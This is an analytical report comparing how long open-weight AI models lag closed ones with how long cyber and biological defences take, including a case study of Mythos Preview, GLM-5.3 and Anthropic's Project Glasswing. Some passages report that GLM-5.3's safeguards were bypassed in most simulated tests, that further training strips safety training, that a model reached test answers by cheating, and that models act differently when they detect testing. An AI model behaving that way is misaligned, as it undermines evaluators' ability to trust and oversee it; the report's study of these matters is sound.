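# The open-weight lag compared with the time defenders need to adapt

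## What is being compared, and when each clock starts and stops

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed AI model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer, who can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The most capable models are usually closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a recent lag of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Policy researchers often treat this lag as time for society to prepare for misuse. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the defences take, which can be anything from repairing a web browser to licensing a vaccine.

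### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. Developers who publish them usually keep back the training code and data, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". The weights alone are enough for misuse. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot close their account or read logs of what they do. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file earlier can keep it or post it elsewhere, and the developer cannot force a repair on those copies.

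A developer can shut off access to a closed model, which it cannot do once other people hold the weights. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two of its models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied the same day.

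*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly from inside the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai, concedes that a developer loses sight of how people use a model once the weights are out. The released model keeps its safety training, but a few steps of further training can often remove it. One skilled team can do this and post the modified model for everyone else to download. The paper adds that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. It also counts a benefit to defenders, who can run such models on their own systems without depending on a few companies.

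A release can come in steps. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. The lag ends when the weights are published, because until then Z.ai could have withdrawn the model.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner called the lag the "adaptation buffer" in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner is a policy researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and a former OpenAI board member. She was responding to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft and building safeguards into the models.

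She accepts most of their premises: that AI will probably make it easier to hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, that some people will try, that present protections are unreliable, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that the only remedy is to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

Toner's reason is cost. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. By her account, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government concerned with the most advanced systems can therefore watch a small number of very large data centres, but one concerned with a fixed ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power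 grid, has to watch more people each year as the price falls. Toner asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons that needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a few acres of soil. Such a regime would become more invasive and less effective over time.

The capability will spread, but for a while defenders can see what is coming, and Toner wants them to use that time to build defences. Her examples include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, adding new AI tools to widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these need no AI. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers the list as a sketch.

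The argument depends on whether preventing the spread is unrealistic. Toner's claim is narrower than her title suggests. She wants developers to continue keeping frontier models private for some months or years, and objects only to a plan that depends on preventing the spread permanently. Later events have mostly supported her on this point. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred from it that the agencies no longer thought it possible to confine AI's offensive cyber abilities to benign users. The agencies' emphasis on urgent preparation is consistent with his inference.

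*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. Toner added the idea that the time for adapting is limited. Her argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems escaping human control. She also warns that very fast progress could make the buffer too short. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) object in *Beyond Glasswing* that a buffer provides time but no plan for using it.

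### The usable window

The lag is only a rough guide to the time defenders have. Attackers may not take up a new model on the day it appears, and defenders may not grasp on the first day what the closed model can do. Let L be the lag, u the delay before attackers adopt the open-weight model, and r the delay before defenders recognise the threat. If the closed model appears at time 0, the open-weight model follows at L and attackers are using it at L + u. Defenders start work at r. The usable window W is the difference:

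W = L + u − r

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January and defenders understand the threat on 1 February. An open-weight model matches the closed one on 1 June, and attackers have put it to use by 1 July. Then L = 5 months, u = 1 and r = 1, so the window is W = 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 months, from February to July. The window equals the lag only because u and r are equal. If defenders had needed until 1 April, r would be 3 and the window would be 3 months.

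Early warning makes r negative. If the company briefs defenders on 1 December, a month before release, then r = −1 and W = 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 months. Toner made this point when she argued that better forecasting lengthens the buffer, as delayed release does. She thought the buffer for one biological danger had already started by April 2025, because OpenAI had announced that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

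The comparison is more complicated when only some defenders can use the closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), to a limited group, which TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts at about 150 organisations. A hospital outside such a group may read about the model on the first day but be unable to search its own systems with it. For work that requires a model of that strength, the hospital's clock cannot start until it gets one. If it has to wait for the open-weight release, the 5 months of lag pass before it can begin, and in the example above W shrinks to u, which is one month. Work that needs no such model, like installing a supplier's updates, can begin as soon as the updates arrive. Each group of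 defenders therefore has its own W, which can differ from task to task.

Of the three quantities, u is the least certain, and no good measurement of it seems to exist. In software it may be close to zero. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. This was a researcher's demonstration, so it doesn't show when criminals first did the same, but the price would deter few of them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders do, and face fewer barriers. For biological attacks, u is probably longer because they also require materials and laboratory work.

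Two problems make recognition harder and increase r. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which evidence of a risk arrives slowly while capabilities advance quickly, so officials must either act early and risk entrenching measures that do not work, or wait and risk leaving people exposed. They also report that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability before release.

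The formula also assumes that the threat comes through a newly released open-weight model. The window would end sooner if someone stole closed weights or a hostile state built an equivalent model. Toner mentions another possibility, that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no lag. W is best read as the time available if none of these things happens first.

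### Five stages of defence

The open-weight lag is compared with the time a defence takes. A defence passes through five stages, which look different from field to field.

| Stage | A software flaw | A vaccine | A legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Someone learns that attackers could find and use it | Health agencies identify the pathogen | Officials accept that the problem needs a rule |
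| Design | Programmers write a fix | Researchers develop a candidate | Drafters produce a text |
| Approval | Maintainers test and accept the fix | Regulators judge the trial results | A legislature or agency adopts it |
| Deployment | Vendors ship the update and most owners install it | Factories make doses and clinics give them | The rule takes effect and most firms comply |
| Slow remainder | Owners of old or neglected machines catch up | Clinics reach the last groups of people | Late or reluctant firms comply |

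The formula for W already subtracts r, the length of the recognition stage. The defence clock therefore starts when recognition ends, and the defence time to compare with W is the sum of the other four stages. Counting recognition again would make every defence look slower than it is.

AI speeds up some stages more than others. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reviewed the months after Anthropic announced Mythos and found that new models had increased the speed and volume of vulnerability discovery without a matching gain in repair. Repair lags partly because fixes need approval. Skipping tests to save a week can cause the kind of outage the fix was meant to prevent. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world.

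The slow remainder of defenders is a separate stage because its delays have different causes from those in ordinary deployment. Ee and Kraprayoon write about hospitals, utilities and port authorities that run old systems, cannot easily interrupt service and lose skilled staff to richer employers. A faster fix from the vendor does little for them. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Toner similarly said that a disaffected teenager will start using a new model long before thousands of infrastructure operators have updated their code. She expected a dangerous transition even if AI favours defenders in the end.

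Some stages can also start before anyone recognises a particular threat. A government can fill a stockpile or build vaccine factories years ahead, which shortens the defence time that remains once the threat appears.

### Finished, or far enough along

"Is the window long enough?" can mean either whether the defence is finished when the window closes (completion) or what share of exposed systems or people it protects on that date (coverage).

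Invented figures for a software fix show how this works with the same 5-month window. The vendor publishes the fix after one month, half of all machines have it after two, and 80 per cent have it after five. The last fifth take another two years. The defence fits easily within the window if it counts as finished on publication, but misses by two years if every machine must have the fix. People using either definition can accept that coverage was 80 per cent when the window closed, though this leaves open whether 80 per cent is enough.

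How much coverage is enough depends on the danger. Vaccinated people often slow the spread of an infection, so a vaccine can do a lot to protect people who never receive it. An unpatched hospital gets much less protection from other organisations' updates. In DNA screening, a small gap can matter a great deal, because a buyer refused by nine suppliers can try a tenth.

It also matters who is left out. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China during Covid-19. Strict controls gave the country about two years to prepare, and it had designed and approved vaccines, but these were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and uptake was low among elderly people, who were most likely to die. A wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Similarly, the percentage of machines protected can make a defence look better than it is if it counts a water plant and a home laptop equally.

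Seven defences have a long enough record to compare with the window. Three are stages of fixing software: finding and repairing flaws, getting browser updates to users, and installing updates in companies, hospitals and utilities. Two address biological threats: vaccines and drugs, and the screening of DNA orders. The remaining two are legal rules and technical standards, which many of the others depend on. Most of the seven appear in Toner's sketch or in the table of protective measures that Bengio and colleagues compiled. They are held up at different stages, so comparing them is more informative than comparing seven cases of slow patching. The table also lists media literacy and the detection of AI-generated fakes, but these are hard to time because there is no clear date on which, for example, a population becomes media-literate. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well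 any such measure works against AI-enabled harm, so the best available timings come largely from threats unrelated to AI.

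## How long the open-weight lag is

Estimates made in 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to about ten. Researchers infer the lag from test scores because they can't directly observe the day an open-weight model catches up. Their estimates depend on which tests they choose and what they count as catching up.

### Matching a score to a date

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the date a closed model first reached that score.

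Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag at that level was 64 days.

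Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same model, counted from 1 September to 3 December, the date of the post. This figure is the age of the best open-weight performance on a given day, so it grows by one every day until a better open-weight model appears. It is useful for describing how far apart the two groups of models are now, but a defender worried about a capability at level 337 had only 64 days.

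The method also tends to pick out the shortest of several lags, because a strong new open-weight model passes a range of scores at once, and closed models passed the lower ones earlier. For example, Claude Fable 5 reached 323 on the same index around 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed both 323 and 337 on 4 November. Unless another open-weight model reached those levels in between, defenders had 148 days at level 323 and 64 days at level 337.

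*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding test, avoids this problem by measuring the lag at each score level separately. On most tests, the team set a threshold at every 5 percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. Few tests include every important model, so the team had to judge, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, which crossings were likely to be really the first.

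### General ability

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the average for the first five months of that year at 4 months.

That increase probably means little, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the first figure and Epoch had changed its method. In the first study, Epoch averaged the lag across index scores. In the second, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and measured how far back one had to go to find a leading closed model that was not significantly better.

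To decide whether a model was "not significantly better", Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. This was above GPT-5, then eight months old, at 150.0, and below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, at 153.5. K2.6 had not caught Gemini 3 Pro if catching up requires a higher score, but it may well have done so under Epoch's rule, because the scores are uncertain by more than two points. Requiring a higher score raises Epoch's average lag from 4 months to 6.

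The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets longer lags on general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3, which came out on 16 June 2026, and places it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about 6 months. CAISI borrows its method from the scoring of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

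p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. CAISI fitted the equation to results from 35 models on 15 tests, and compared the resulting abilities with release dates.

The same method shows how much ability a lag of several months can represent. In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI judged the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

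### Cyber skills

Several of the defences compared here are against hacking, so the lag in cyber skills matters more for them than the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months as of 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate cyber index.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

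One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI has 96 such tasks but used only those that allowed historical comparisons. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from 4 months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5 months older.

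The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average over ten runs, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not the best model at cyber tasks even when it was new.

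Together these results give AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long job. It may also slightly underrate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap had therefore narrowed by mid-2026, but AISI says this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

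CAISI's cyber tests also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of 4 months, so two government institutes using mostly different tests agree on this model. But GLM-5.2 was well short of the newest closed models. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent. CAISI (2026) published its findings on 17 July, a month after GLM-5.2's weights became public.

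The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together that month, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, and it bases its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

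| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 tests, each score level timed separately | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
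| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Where the longer figures come from

Some sources still give ranges that reach 18 months. The upper end reflects GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which open-weight developers were slow to match. In a 2024 study reported by TIME, Epoch AI found a lag of about one year, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matching the first GPT-4 after about 16 months. Epoch AI later gave the range of its earlier estimate as 5 to 22 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) also reports that more than a year passed before an open-weight model equalled GPT-4 on the WeirdML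 tasks.

These figures are out of date. Epoch's later studies put the lag at 3 to 4 months, and the estimates for models released since the start of 2025 are 10 months or less.

The Llama case also shows that a model's measured lag depends heavily on which closed model it is compared with. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release on 23 July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on 13 May. Llama 3.1 passed the level of GPT-4o ten weeks after GPT-4o came out, but it passed the level of the first GPT-4 only after 16 months.

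Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open-weight developers need to match the first closed model of each new type halves with every generation. By their tests, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. For the later models that work as agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. A steady decline is uncertain, because the analysis covers only three generations and the result depends on which model one treats as the first of its type.

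The WeirdML team reaches the opposite conclusion. In its data the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated a straight line through the lags on one index and reached zero on 3 December 2026, though it warned that a single test might mislead. Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on that date. A lag that fluctuates within a range of several months fits the record better than one heading for zero.

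### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag probably depends most on the choice of tests. For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, the estimate is about 2 months on the tests DeepSeek selected and 8 months on CAISI's. DeepSeek concedes a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public.

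Developers can tune a model to public tests or let the questions get into its training data. This would explain why the WeirdML team found lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests and only 4 to 6 on public ones. Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80 per cent.

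Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the WeirdML team notes that faulty hosting can lower scores unnoticed. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. It still found V4 Pro 8 months behind, so hosting faults are unlikely to explain the whole lag. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers of every kind train on tasks like those in the tests.

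The gap also varies by skill. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent against Mythos 5's 78.0, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.ai's own results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came third on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested.

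By these figures, open-weight models had almost caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Fable 5 on their mix of coding, research and office tasks, yet it failed at the hardest part of ExploitBench on every attempt. In visual skills, open-weight models trail by about 7 months on Epoch's test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture. The lag that matters to a defender is the one in whichever skill an attacker still lacks.

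All of these figures also leave out the levels that no open-weight model has reached. The WeirdML team distinguishes two questions: how old are the closed models that today's open-weight models can equal, and when will open-weight models equal today's best closed ones? Only the first can be answered at the time it is asked. In April 2026 defenders wanted to know how long they had before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, but the available studies measured only how long earlier catch-ups had taken. The past lag may underestimate that time if closed developers have just made an unusually large jump, or overestimate it if open-weight developers have just sped up.

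The starting date is also disputable. Nearly all the counts begin when a closed model becomes available, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Counting from that date would increase Llama's lag from 16 months to about 23. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public release of Fable 5.

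For most defenders, the release date is the right starting point for measuring the lag, unless the developer briefs them earlier. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the lag in matching Fable 5's level starts in June, although selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview since April.

Open-weight models may be catching up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, writes that one can make a case for a lag of 4 to 7 months if one ignores that GLM-5.2 "is distilled from Claude", leaves out the Mythos class and counts from public release. Defenders may not need to care how a model acquired a skill, since attackers can use it either way. But Mowshowitz thinks GLM-5.2 generalises less well than the closed models it matches. If so, its scores overstate what it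 could do against an unfamiliar target.

Limiting a model to a small group of users might also lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot use distillation, which means training on a model's answers, if they cannot query the model. None of the estimates isolates this effect.

Finally, a capability takes longer to reach cheap hardware. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman forecast that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one such card in about 18 months, in late 2027. Including GLM-5.2's lag, that would be roughly two years after the closed model it matched.

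This further delay is part of u, the adoption delay, and it protects only against people who must own the hardware, because others can rent it. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with the closed models that these two models roughly matched.

### A short, a middle and a long lag

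Three values of L cover the recent evidence well enough to set against defence times.

The short lag is 3 months, close to Epoch's 2025 average and Raschka's count for December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of only two months, but that looks unusually short.

The middle estimate of the lag is 6 months, and it is the best single guess for attacks on software. CAISI's general result for GLM-5.2 and Epoch's stricter count are both about 6 months, Epoch's cyber index is slightly higher, and AISI's range includes 6 months.

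The long lag is 12 months, which is also the top of the range in the Singapore Consensus. It is somewhat longer than the 8 to 10 months found on private tests, to allow for a jump in closed models that others take unusually long to match. A defence that needs more than a year after recognition would come too late on any of the recent estimates, unless attackers were slow to act.

The values are less certain for biology. None of these studies gives a separate lag for biological skills, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. For vaccines, drugs and DNA screening, the same three values are stand-ins from tests of general and hacking skills.

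## Finding and fixing flaws between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skill at building attacks, on 14 August. Z.ai held the weights back at first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The window between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights therefore lasted 143 days, or 4.7 months, which is between the short lag of 3 months and the middle lag of 6.

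Defenders who judged by the open-weight models of early August would have expected the lag to last longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, rather than building a new base model. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, and GLM-5.3, which came out two months after GLM-5.2, scored 54.4 per cent.

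### How closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

The 143 days are a true lag only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. It came very close at building exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, and Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). The standard error of the difference is roughly 2.3 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the gap of 1.5 points.

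Outside tests of GLM-5.3 are better evidence than claims by Anthropic or Z.ai, because both companies had reasons to present the model as strong. Z.ai was advertising a product. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and a dangerous open-weight rival makes its decision to restrict Mythos look prudent.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the model, reports that on 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking does not include Mythos Preview. CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, 57 per cent, is close to Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3, though CAISI and Z.ai may have set up their models differently.

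Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

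This probably leaves GLM-5.3 short of Mythos Preview. A model that can complete only 3 of 13 scenarios will succeed in at most 23 per cent of its runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists a success rate of 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview on the same test, although Irregular may have changed the scenarios between the two evaluations.

GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws are harder to interpret than its scores for exploiting them. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to spot them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it remembered from training. Sometimes the memory gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Remembering a clean copy of the code can help a model spot a planted flaw, but it is less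 likely to help with a real undiscovered flaw, which has usually been in the code all along.

It is also unclear how much Mythos Preview improved the finding of flaws. Epoch AI placed it about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, but on an index consisting mostly of exploit-building tests. Epoch had no flaw-finding test hard enough to separate the best models. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations jumped after April, but Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. If so, attackers already had part of this ability before April, and the 143 days apply mainly to turning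 flaws into attacks.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. When safeguards are weak, attackers do not need to retrain the model to remove them.

For building exploits, 28 August is a fair closing date. For long attacks across a network, the window may have stayed open longer.

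### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing has two parts. In the first, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in software they build or maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later. In the second part, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reported flaws to the programmers who maintain them, often without pay.

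The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and those fixes never enter the public count.

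The open-source part is easier to follow. The May figures below come from the first dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the November figures come from the latest update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Outside security firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
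| Anthropic reported after this review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the same May totals, 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, to a security mailing list the day after they appeared. Maintainers had fixed 6 per cent of the reported flaws 45 days after the Mythos announcement, and 12 per cent after 209 days. Users may not have installed these source-code fixes.

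Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. By 22 May, they had fixed 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, and 22 (2 per cent) of the other 1,066.

The window closed between these two counts. On 26 August, two days before the release of the GLM-5.3 weights, the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed candidates and 4,576 confirmed flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings but omits some fixes. That is about 4 per cent of the flaws confirmed by 26 August. If all 629 fixes in the November count had been in place by that date and had all repaired confirmed flaws, they would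 have covered 14 per cent. The share of confirmed open-source flaws with a fix was therefore probably between 4 and 14 per cent when the window closed.

Slow maintainers account for only part of this, because most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer. By November, outside firms had reviewed a sixth of them, and of the 6,009 flaws those firms confirmed, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Between 22 May and 26 August, the firms reviewed about 32 candidates a day. At that rate, reviewing the 31,590 that remained in November would take more than two and a half years.

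Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects with its strongest models at the maintainers' request. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the shortage of human reviewers as the bottleneck. The service sends findings straight to maintainers without human review, which shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving more of the checking to maintainers. It opened on 8 October, 41 days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

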